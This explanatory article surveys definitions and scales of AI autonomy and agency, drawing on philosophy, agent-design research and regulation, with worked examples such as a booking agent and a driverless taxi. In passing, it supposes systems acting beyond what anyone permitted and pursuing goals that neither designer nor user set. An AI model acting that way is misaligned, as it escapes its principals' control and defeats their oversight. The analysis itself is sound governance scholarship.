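# Whether AI systems will gain more autonomy, and when autonomy becomes agency

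## What autonomy and agency mean

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), autonomy usually means the extent to which a system acts without human involvement. Agency means the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Companies now run AI systems that write software, answer customers and drive taxis with little supervision, and they call many of these systems agents. Whether people will keep handing over more work depends on engineering, money and safety. Whether a system that works alone is an agent in the way a person or an animal is remains a separate question. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about it, partly because they define both words differently.

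*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) distinguishes software that drafts a travel itinerary on request from software that also makes the bookings and checks them for clashes with other schedules. If a firm leaves the booking software running unattended overnight, the software is autonomous in the everyday engineering sense, at least for bookings, but this doesn't establish that it is an agent. A ten-line script that buys the same train ticket every Monday also runs unattended, and few people would call it an agent. Conversely, a human travel clerk who must telephone for approval before each purchase has almost no autonomy in her job, yet she is plainly an agent because she acts, has reasons for what she does, and does it on someone's behalf.

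### Models, tools, scaffolds and policies

The model is the trained component of the booking program, here a large language model, which takes in text and produces text in reply. A tool is a function, such as a flight search or a payment, that the model can call to fetch information or change something outside itself. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. It also gives the model repeated turns, so that the result of a flight search comes back as new text and the model can produce the next step instead of stopping after one answer.

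A policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what a system observes to what it does. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, calls much the same thing an "agent function". Its example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its current square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. One could in principle write the rule as a table with a row for every possible history of observations, though for most systems the table would be infinite without a limit on the history's length.

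In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, training produces the policy. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, give the equation that underlies it, due to Richard Bellman:

$$V(x) = \max_{a \in \Gamma(x)} \{ F(x, a) + \beta V(T(x, a)) \}$$

Here $V(x)$ is the value of being in state $x$, $\Gamma(x)$ is the set of actions open in that state, $F(x,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$, $T(x,a)$ is the state that follows, and $\beta$ sets how much later rewards count. In every state, the best policy picks the action that maximizes the sum in braces. Benthall and Clark add that there are many trivial ways to satisfy such an equation. That is a good reason not to infer agency from a policy alone, since the two-square vacuum cleaner has one too.

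The industry uses "AI agent" to mean a model given tools that let it take actions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the field and finds that the wording varies from firm to firm. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. The booking program fits both descriptions, but a person could accept that and still deny that it has agency.

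### Three senses of autonomy

In its plainest sense, autonomy means working without supervision. Wooldridge's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* uses the word to mean that a system can act without intervention from humans or other systems, and that it controls its own internal state and behaviour. Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* calls roughly this idea the "engineering sense", a label borrowed from Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman.

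Autonomy of this kind comes in degrees. A system's granted autonomy is what it is permitted to do without human involvement, and its exercised autonomy is what it actually does without that involvement. If the booking program is allowed to spend $2,000 without asking but still asks about every hotel, its exercised autonomy is much smaller than its granted autonomy. Exercised autonomy can also exceed granted autonomy, when a system does something that nobody permitted.

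Some writers would rather not call machines autonomous. Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, argue that driverless cars have no moral agency and that calling them autonomous leads to invalid conclusions about how to keep such machines ethical. Tollon thinks that even the engineering sense of the word misdescribes how developers build these systems in practice. Both objections have some force, but people need a word for how much a machine does unattended, and "autonomy" is the one they already use.

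Russell and Norvig give autonomy another meaning. A system lacks autonomy, in their sense, to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts, which are what it takes in through its sensors. Their examples are insects. A dung beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone removes the ball on the way, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. A sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes inside to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and it will repeat this dozens of times without changing its plan.

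Nobody supervises either insect, so by that measure both are entirely autonomous. By Russell and Norvig's measure they have very little autonomy, because evolution supplied their plan and experience cannot change it. Like the beetle, the Monday ticket script cannot adapt, and it keeps requesting the same train even if the railway withdraws it. A booking program that learns which connections its user tends to miss, and starts allowing more time for them, has gained autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, even if a manager still approves every purchase.

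Language models are hard to classify here. Their developers did not write most of the models' knowledge by hand, which seems to count towards autonomy. But a model that stays fixed after training keeps no information from one night's bookings for the next unless the scaffold stores it.

Philosophers often use "autonomy" in a stronger sense than either of these, to mean self-government, or acting on aims that one can examine, endorse and revise. Tollon describes the version used in debates about responsibility, in which others may praise or blame people because they choose freely how to act and do so for reasons they can claim as their own. A full night of unsupervised bookings is not evidence of autonomy in this sense. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* contrasts the popular picture of an autonomous machine, which sets its own agenda free of any constraint, with the view in deontological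 ethics (the ethics of duty) that ethical constraints are part of autonomy itself. A machine that was autonomous in the deontological sense would have to be ethical, so a deontologist may welcome the claim that a machine has become more autonomous, which an engineer may take as a warning.

### Three senses of agent

The word "agent" comes from the Latin *agere*, to do or to drive, and Benthall and Clark point out that in this basic sense anything that does anything is an agent. Russell and Norvig define the term slightly more narrowly, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. For software, receiving keystrokes, file contents or network packets counts as perceiving, and writing a file or sending a packet counts as acting, so the booking program is clearly an agent under this definition.

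Nearly everything else also fits Russell and Norvig's definition. Franklin and Graesser (1996) objected in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that if the environment is whatever provides input and receives output, every program is an agent. Russell and Norvig do not seem troubled by this. They write that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They offer the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. That is reasonable for a textbook, but it gives little help to someone who wants to know whether the booking program is more like the calculator or the clerk.

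In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. Suppose a clerk books the 6.40 train and her employer asks why. She gives a reason if she answers "because the meeting starts at nine", but rejects the question if she answers "my finger slipped". Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that such a reason consists of a desire, or some other favourable attitude, and a belief about how to satisfy it, and that together these must cause the action. Tollon describes this causal approach as the most widely accepted view of the metaphysics of agency.

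For the booking program, the test is whether anything in it plays the part of the desire and the belief, or whether the program only produces the same output as a clerk who had them. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi took the sceptical side at a May 2026 symposium organised by the Canadian AI consortium IVADO and recorded in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026). She argued that large language models reproduce patterns in linguistic data but have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that behaving like an agent does not show that a system has the capacities that make agency possible.

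Dominic Martin, who works on ethics and political philosophy, proposed a less demanding standard at the same meeting. An agent needs some representation of the world, some motivational state such as a goal or preference, and the ability to act in light of both. A program with a stored itinerary, a target price and a payment tool comes close to meeting this standard, provided that a target price stored in its scaffold counts as a motivational state. Hattiangadi would presumably say it does not, and successful bookings would not settle the question.

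Lawyers and economists use "agent" in another sense, for a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. The agent is supposed to serve the principal's purpose, whatever the agent's own wishes. Software can also do this work, as Tollon shows with the example of a stockbroker. Clients once telephoned a broker to buy shares, but now they place an order on a trading platform, which executes it within given parameters without anyone specifying each action. Johnson and Noorman count this as agency, by analogy with a lawyer acting for a client, but they leave moral responsibility with people. They observe that a traffic light and a traffic officer perform the same function at a junction but are not morally the same.

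### Whether autonomy or agency comes first

Engineers generally treat autonomy as an ingredient of agency. Wooldridge reports a consensus that autonomy is central to the notion of an agent and little agreement beyond that. His own definition is a computer system, situated in some environment, which can act autonomously there so as to meet its "design objectives". Lassiter and Bent likewise list autonomy among five dimensions along which a system can be more or less of an agent, together with interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. (Goal-directedness, a term that needs more care than it usually gets, is the degree to which behaviour is explained by its tendency to bring about a particular outcome.)

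Many philosophers reverse the order, holding that there are many sorts of agents and only some achieve self-government. Jeff Sebo laid out a scheme of this kind at the IVADO symposium. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and what he called adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the capacity to assess and revise those beliefs and desires in the light of reasons. Autonomy in effect appears twice in his scheme, as a modest ingredient of minimal agency and as something like self-government in rational agency.

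The clearest formal statement of the philosophers' order comes from computer science. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines three nested classes in Z, a specification language based on set theory. An object is a set of actions and a set of attributes, which are its perceivable features. An agent is an object with at least one goal, which is a state of affairs to achieve, also represented as a set of attributes. An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation.

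| Class | What it has | A coffee cup | A factory robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Actions and attributes | Standing on a table, of use to nobody | Powered, but with no goal to direct its arms |
| Agent | The above, and at least one goal | Holding someone's coffee | Riveting a panel onto a hull |
| Autonomous agent | The above, and at least one motivation | Never | Generating its own goals as conditions change |

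Luck and d'Inverno count the cup as an agent because they define agency as acting for someone or something. Earlier writers had quoted the dictionary's definition of an agent as something that exerts power or produces an effect, and Luck and d'Inverno complained that these writers had left out the second entry, "one who acts for another". A cup of coffee serves the drinker's purpose, so it is the drinker's agent for storing coffee. Its agency is temporary and depends on the observer. For example, a waiter will leave a half-full cup of lemon tea on the table if it seems to be a customer's, but may clear it away if it seems abandoned.

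Franklin and Graesser interpreted the same two dictionary senses of "agent" the opposite way. They reasoned that anyone who acts in place of another must first be able to act, so they set out to define acting. Their choice looks better for sorting machines, because if we learn that a thing is an agent by Luck and d'Inverno's definition, we learn something about its user and almost nothing about the thing itself.

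Their account of autonomy does more work. If every agent takes its goals from some other agent, the chain has to start somewhere, and Luck and d'Inverno start it with motivations. A motivation is a desire or preference that can generate goals without itself describing a state of the world. Greed is one, and it may give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. Their robot has three: achievement, which they define as fixing tyres onto cars; hunger, defined as keeping up its power; and self-preservation, defined as avoiding breakdown. Normally the robot generates goals about tyres. When its battery runs low it may replace them with the goal of recharging, and when it is close to overheating it can generate the goal of pausing. In simplified notation,

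$$\text{next actions} = f_{m}(\text{goals}, \text{percepts}, \text{environment})$$

where the subscript $m$ stands for the robot's motivations. A plain agent has a fixed rule $f$ for choosing actions. In an autonomous agent the motivations determine which rule is in force, and they can also produce new goals to feed into it. Luck and d'Inverno treat autonomy in this sense as absolute, so that a thing either has it or does not, which puts them at odds with everyone who speaks of degrees.

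This account is weakest on where the motivations come from. Luck and d'Inverno call the robot autonomous because nobody imposes its goals, but an engineer decided that achievement would consist of fixing tyres. By the same reasoning, a booking program would be autonomous if its scaffold listed "save money" and "avoid tired travellers" and the program derived from these the goal of finding a later flight. That is a real difference from the Monday script, but it falls well short of self-government, since neither the robot nor the program examines its motivations or could reject them. Luck and d'Inverno also left open how goals arise from motivations, though their claim of autonomy depends on that step.

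Franklin and Graesser defined an autonomous agent as a system within an environment that senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it senses later. Wooldridge's "design objectives" belong primarily to a designer, so the term does not apply to animals, which nobody designed. An agenda belongs to the running system, and Franklin and Graesser meant it to cover both evolved drives in animals and goals designed in by another agent. The other parts of their definition exclude a payroll program, because its output does not normally affect what it senses later and it runs once and waits for the next call instead of acting continually over time. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that watched a person type and corrected mistakes on the fly might qualify.

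Franklin and Graesser count an agenda as the system's "own" if it is at work in the system, wherever the goals came from. A year earlier, Luck and d'Inverno had reserved the words "its own agenda" for motivated agents, whose goals originate within the system. Payne's later course slides, *Intelligent Agents* (2013), replaced "design objectives" with "delegated objectives", which brings back the principal. In the booking program, the designed objective, the delegated objective and the goal the program actually pursues can all differ. The vendor may have designed it to earn commission, the traveller has delegated a cheap trip to Lisbon, and the goal it actually pursues overnight could be neither of these.

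Much of the disagreement over whether autonomy or agency comes first disappears once running unsupervised is distinguished from governing oneself. A system may have to run unsupervised to count as an agent, and may then need a great deal more before it governs itself. A real disagreement remains about systems whose goals all come from outside. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued at the IVADO symposium that agency involves pursuing one's own ends, and that AI agents, however interactive and adaptable, work towards goals that other people assign. Sebo cautioned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, whom biology and upbringing also shape. His caution seems right to a point, because if outside influence on goals were enough to rule out agency, there would be no agents. Anyone who wants to exclude the booking program on these grounds has to explain which kinds of outside origin matter,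 which looks difficult given the example of the tyre robot.

### How regulators define the terms

Legislators have mostly avoided the problem. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describe autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, which is only the engineering sense of the word. The definition does not mention agents or address whether a system's objectives are its own.

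Singapore released a framework specifically for agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. Raji and Bashir, who knew of no other formal framework devoted to the subject, quote its acknowledgement that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent". Instead of defining agents, the framework describes them as commonly planning and acting with some independence over several steps, towards a goal that the user sets. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has since issued version 1.5 of the document, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

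This approach is sensible for a regulator, who can set rules about spending limits, approvals and records for what the booking program may do unattended without first needing a theory of reasons or motivations. But such rules then rest on autonomy alone, and the Act refers to "varying levels" of autonomy without giving firms a way to measure the level of their own products.

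## A driverless taxi and the scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded the autonomy of road vehicles for years, and many of the scales researchers now propose for AI agents borrow from theirs. The division of labour is easy to see in a taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company. By 2025 Waymo was selling rides with nobody in the driver's seat in several American cities, including Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

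The passenger chooses the destination and can end the ride early. The car chooses the route, its speed and when to brake, balancing safety against speed and comfort as traffic changes. Waymo chooses which streets its cars may serve and what a ride costs. It also monitors the cars remotely, and a car may request help from a human when it meets a situation it cannot resolve. The taxi therefore has wide granted autonomy over how it drives, but none over its destinations, service area or fares.

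### Six levels of driving

The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) sorts vehicles into six levels, from 0 to 5. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts this scale to AI agents in general, with levels labeled A.0 to A.5 and the principal in the driver's place.

| Level | A car, on the SAE scale | An AI agent, on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale |
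|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human does all the driving | The system acts only as the principal dictates |
| 1 | One automated system assists the driver | The system does a single task, and the principal directly oversees the rest |
| 2 | Several automated functions work together, but the driver must stay engaged | The system does a range of tasks, and the principal must be ready to take control at any time |
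| 3 | The car handles all the driving in certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over | The system does most tasks, and the principal supplies input for critical decisions |
| 4 | The car does all the driving in specific conditions, with no driver needed | The system does all tasks in certain circumstances, and the principal keeps oversight for when those circumstances fail |
| 5 | The car does all the driving in all conditions | The system does all tasks without oversight or control |

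The steps on the SAE scale change different things. From level 0 to level 2, the machine takes on more of the driving, for example steering at level 1 and both steering and acceleration at level 2, while the human still watches the road. At level 3 the car watches the road, and the human takes over if something goes wrong. At level 4 the car has to handle those failures itself. Level 5 only removes the limits on where and when the car can drive. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) traces the levels to three variables: how bounded the environment is, who is responsible for the driving, and who steps in when it fails.

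A Waymo taxi and an empty shuttle that circles one car park at walking pace are both at level 4, so the level alone does not show how much a vehicle can do.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's version has this problem to a greater degree, because "all tasks" has no fixed meaning for a language model with a browser and a payment tool, whereas everyone knows roughly what "all the driving" includes. The software that books trips overnight might sit at A.4 for train tickets and at A.0 for everything else. The human's job at level 3 also differs between cars and agents, since a driver on standby for an emergency does something quite different from a manager who answers a question about the budget. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy, the top of their scale, undesirable unless the system is well aligned and developers have contained its effects and limited its capabilities.

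Other scales use similar numbers for different things. Cihon and colleagues compare several with the SAE's. On a scale for medical robots, a level 4 robot makes decisions under human oversight. On a scale of human oversight, a level 4 system acts first and informs a human afterwards. The software company LangChain grades agents by the range of actions open to them, and its level 4 system chooses its own steps from a list of actions that humans have fixed. On a scale drawn from the work of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, level 4 means completing tasks that take a person about a day, such as replicating a machine-learning paper. That last scale measures capability, so a model could reach level 4 in a laboratory even if its owner never lets it act alone.

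### One research request, handled five ways

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built a scale around the user instead. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. To illustrate the levels, they imagine one agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools, working on a computer it shares with its user. The user asks for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

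At level 1 the user is an operator who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when asked, and offers code completions when the user starts charting a dataset.

At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They split the work, so the agent reads reports while the user handles the hypotheses and the data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can take over any of the agent's work at any time.

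At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out the research, but it asks the user which parts of the literature to examine more closely and checks its references with them. The user can pause the agent and request changes but can't edit its output directly.

At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan but doesn't ask for comments, and it returns to the user only when something blocks it, such as a login page, or when it needs approval. For example, it chooses a format for the report and asks the user only to approve or reject it.

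At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent delivers a finished report with code and figures, and while it works the user can only read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues worry that approvers at level 4 will stop paying attention and approve everything. The agent would then be at level 4 by design but close to level 5 in practice, and its exercised autonomy would have grown without anyone deciding that it should.

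On their scale, the taxi is nearly level 5, because the passenger is the user and has nothing to approve and no steering wheel to take over. It falls short of level 5 because a passenger who can change the destination has more say than a pure observer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead put Waymo at A.4 because the company keeps human oversight in reserve. Both ratings are reasonable, but a level of autonomy means little unless readers know whose involvement it counts. The first scale measures independence from the passenger, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's measures independence from everyone.

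### Autonomy as a design decision

In the research example, only the arrangement between agent and user changed from level to level. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a "deliberate design decision", which developers can make separately from decisions about capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined job.

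Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency. One of their example agents has a calculator as its only tool but runs continuously in the background, doing large volumes of calculations that nobody checks. They rate it high in autonomy and low in agency. They rate another agent, which has many tools but stops to ask for feedback, higher in agency and lower in autonomy.

The example is more convincing about autonomy than about agency. Feng and colleagues define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, but their two agents differ in how many tools they have. A clerk whose employer takes away her telephone has fewer options but the same beliefs and desires. Feng and colleagues concede that some people deny that artificial agents have true intentions, and say that they use "intention" broadly for whatever prompts an action. Their example therefore separates autonomy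 from range of action, but someone who follows Davidson in explaining action by beliefs and desires could accept all of it and still deny that either program is an agent.

The separation from capability also has limits, which show up in the test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning levels. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches some threshold of accuracy $T$, it is at level 5. If it falls short, the evaluator adds the kind of help an approver gives, then a consultant's, and so on until the agent passes. In symbols,

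$$L = \max\{\ell \in \{1, \dots, 5\} : \text{accuracy with level-}\ell\text{ help} \geq T\}$$

Suppose two firms sell agents with identical approval screens, but one agent is built on a strong model and the other on a weak one. The stronger agent may pass without help while the weaker one needs constant direction, so they receive different autonomy levels despite having the same design. This procedure usefully measures how much help an agent needs, but that depends mostly on the agent's capability.

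*Separating Capability from Permission*, a July 2026 proposal by Zheng, Dong and colleagues, avoids the difficulty by giving capability and permission separate scales. The group works at the oil company ExxonMobil and wrote the scheme for the company's internal reviews. The capability scale runs from a model that returns a result when called, through systems that can advise, complete a defined task or pursue an open-ended goal, to one that could run an entire operation. The permission scale describes what people still do. They carry out the work themselves at level 1, give instructions and act on the advice at level 2, supervise at level 3, set goals and constraints at level 4, and only set policies at level 5.

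A reviewer first rates the system's capability, which sets the highest level of permission it can have. The reviewer then considers the risk and lowers the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at level 1, the developers have to redesign the application. The risk depends heavily on whether people can undo a mistake. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's commits to a source-control repository as reversible and commands to a chemical plant as irreversible.

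They describe two systems that ExxonMobil has deployed. One finds gaps in the data from drilling sensors, diagnoses the cause and launches a job to fill them. It has capability level 4, but the company permits it only level 3, because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data downstream. The second helps engineers review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. It has capability level 3 and permission level 2, so it gives advice and people take every action. A wrong decision about equipment that goes down a well is hard to reverse, and often only an experienced engineer can tell that the advice is wrong.

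The permission scale is a clear measure of granted autonomy, but it does not measure exercised autonomy. Measuring that requires records of what people actually let an agent do, and such records now exist for coding agents.

### Reading autonomy from the code

Cihon and colleagues tried to score an agent's autonomy by reading its orchestration code instead of running the agent. This code is the part of the scaffold that controls how models, tools and users interact. They scored applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source agent framework, as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern impact (what actions the system can take and in what environment), and three concern oversight (how its agents interact, whether they consult a human, and whether anyone can see what they are doing).

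Much of this depends on a few settings. One controls whether an agent asks for human input after every step, only about when to stop, or never. Another controls whether code runs directly on the host computer or inside a container that shields the computer from it. A third limits how many rounds the agents can run before they must stop.

Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight received the highest rating for actions, meaning they could run arbitrary code, and seven received the highest rating for environment. Seven let agents run without consulting the user. None received the highest rating for lack of observability, since all ten kept at least some logs. They may have kept logs because they were open-source projects for developers, who want them for debugging. A closed product might keep logs that its users never see.

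The researchers checked their consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the observed agreement and $\bar{P}_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so a score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The overall score was 0.64, which is respectable, and the score for whether agents consult a human was about the same. The score for actions was only 0.30, and actions are probably the attribute that a safety reviewer most needs to get right. Developers can add their own tools outside AutoGen's settings, so a rater may miss some of what an agent can do.

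Feng and colleagues object that reading code does not capture how user and agent interact. Cihon and colleagues themselves illustrate the difficulty with two agents, one that needs approval after every mouse click and one that needs it only after trying several search tools. Both have a human in the loop, and it isn't obvious from the code which is more autonomous. The method looks best suited to a first pass over thousands of public projects.

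It also found that most applications kept AutoGen's default settings for human oversight, although one, Composio, consistently overrode the default and ran code outside the protective container. The people who write a framework's defaults therefore make much of the decision about an agent's autonomy, perhaps years before anyone builds that agent.

### Agency as a profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of four properties that make up AI agency. The second is efficacy, the ability to perceive and affect an environment. The third is goal complexity, which runs from pursuing one goal directly, through breaking a goal into subgoals and balancing them, to generating new goals without limit. The last is generality, which runs from a single task to the whole range of human cognitive work. A system's four ratings form its "agentic profile". A version of the framework appeared in *Nature*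 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* (2026).

The efficacy rating combines two judgements, one about how much impact a system has within its environment and the other about how consequential that environment is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the results as a grid, but a simple sum reproduces every cell for systems that can act:

$$E = i + j$$

Here $i$ is 1 for constrained impact, 2 for intermediate impact and 3 for comprehensive impact. The term $j$ is 0 for a simulated environment, 1 for an environment where the system affects the world only through people, and 2 for a physical environment. If a system can only observe, its score is 0 in every environment.

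Their 2025 paper rated the first four systems in the table below. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both language models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last row gives a rating under the same rules for a system in current use, ExxonMobil's agent for repairing gaps in drilling data.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
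| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo taxi | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ExxonMobil data agent | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The data agent gets 3 for autonomy because it does most of the work but a person approves consequential actions. It gets 3 for goal complexity because it divides "find and fix data gaps" into detection, diagnosis and repair, then pursues each fairly directly. It gets 2 for generality because all its tasks belong to one domain. Efficacy is harder to rate because the grid has no column for an agent that changes live databases itself. The databases are neither simulated nor physical, and no person carries out each change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had the same trouble with Claude, which they placed mainly in the mediated column even though it could call other programs directly. If the data agent is also placed there, its intermediate impact gives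 it 3 for efficacy.

Zheng and colleagues mention that the company could also use this system only for advice, with people making every repair. Its autonomy and efficacy would then fall to about 2, even though the software stayed the same. A profile therefore describes a system as deployed, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel make a similar point when they call profiles dynamic.

Some of the ratings are debatable. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, gets a lower rating for goal complexity than ChatGPT-3.5, on the grounds that winning at Go is a single goal. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 3, the level for systems that can break a complex goal into subgoals, although the paper says it lacks the reasoning to do this when goals are sufficiently complex.

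On the profile view, there is often no answer to which of two systems is more of an agent. One system clearly ranks above another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Claude with tools ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo. The other three pairs among the original four systems can't be ranked. For example, Waymo scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. To call Waymo more agentic than Claude, one would have to decide how to weigh autonomy against generality, and the framework gives no way to do that.

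Other writers share this view but use different dimensions. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Alan Chan and colleagues listed four characteristics associated with greater agency: achieving goals without detailed instructions, affecting the world directly, acting as if towards a quantifiable objective, and planning over long periods. They declined to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses three dimensions, namely consistency of preferences, independent operation, and persistence in pursuing a goal despite obstacles. *Agency from a causal perspective* uses eight. This variety counts against any claim that one of these lists reveals what agency is, though it is no problem for a regulator choosing what to monitor.

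### Dung's five dimensions

The philosopher Leonard Dung comes closest to making that claim. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) proposes an account of agency based on goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, though Dung leaves open whether it captures the nature of agency or is merely a useful notion.

On his account, a system is minimally goal-directed if it keeps seeking out certain states and maintains them against disturbance, so that describing it as having goals helps to predict, explain or control its behaviour. Bacteria and chess programs qualify, but pocket calculators don't. A more demanding level requires the system to represent the outcomes of its possible actions and choose based on the value of those outcomes, instead of repeating whatever has worked before.

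Dung also distinguishes two levels of autonomy. A minimally autonomous system can start its own behaviour, which excludes a chatbot that does nothing until prompted. A highly autonomous system must also learn, a requirement Dung takes from Russell and Norvig.

Dung uses the word efficacy differently from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. They measure the size of a system's effects and the importance of the place where it has them, while he measures whether it can affect the world without human help. A taxi that drives through real traffic while staff monitor it scores 4 out of 5 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. The monitoring would count against it under Dung's definition, because he reserves high efficacy for systems that act on the physical world without assistance or monitoring.

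For Dung, planning requires a system to have learned that one outcome can be worth having because it leads to another, and the further ahead a system can plan, the more of this capacity it has. Intentionality, an idea he takes from Davidson and other philosophers, is the capacity to act for reasons. He thinks a system has it if it has beliefs that it can combine flexibly and revise in light of evidence, and if it can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. This is close to self-government, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile has no counterpart because they do not require an agent to have humanlike mental states. Their profile does include generality, which is missing from Dung's list.

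Dung argues that a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent at all, since its independence and influence would serve no purpose. A robot that chose its movements at random would not be an agent, even if it ran unsupervised for years and affected its surroundings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also set minimum requirements, denying that something is an agent if it pursues no goal or cannot affect its environment. So "no single threshold" means no threshold between minimal and full agency. There is still a threshold for being an agent at all, and whether a language model meets it is one of the main points in dispute.

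Treating agency as a profile also has an odd consequence for people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes. Dung accepts that they have diminished agency because they lack efficacy, although they score highly on everything else. Most people would say instead that such a patient is as much an agent as anyone but has lost the means to act.

### Whether agency can be a quantity

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) reject the attempt to sort AI systems into levels of agency. They argue that people attribute agency to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social settings, and that it is a mistake to look for it inside an individual system. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". In their view, dividing agency into levels is an instance of commensuration, the conversion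 of differences in quality into differences in amount. They criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for building a framework on definitions from AI research without questioning the assumptions behind them.

The definitions mostly leave out accountability, which Timaite and Castelle consider essential. Agents in human societies have to answer for what they do. Others praise or blame them, and they have rights and duties. Of six definitions from the 1990s that Timaite and Castelle examined, only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included any of this. They suspect that talk of increasingly agentic machines suits companies that would like to blame the machine for a failure.

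Timaite and Castelle compare a person walking, a person driving, and a person behind the wheel of a self-driving car that a corporation designed and built. If the self-driving car hits a cyclist, inspecting its capabilities won't settle who is responsible. They also note that California has both granted and revoked permission for autonomous vehicles to operate. Revoking permission changes what a car may do and who is responsible for it, but not its sensors or software.

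*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) distinguishes basic, autonomous and moral agency. It argues that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. If that is right, moving a system up a scale of tool use or task length does not bring it closer to being an agent.

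Defenders of profiles can easily answer part of Timaite and Castelle's objection. A profile with several dimensions and no total does not reduce agency to one quantity, and its levels are ordered categories, so level 4 need not be twice level 2. But the objection does apply to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy rating. The rating in effect adds impact and environment together, so a machine with slight physical effects gets the same score as a system with substantial influence over people's decisions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the grid a heuristic and admit that the weightings may need adjusting, which concedes the objection for efficacy.

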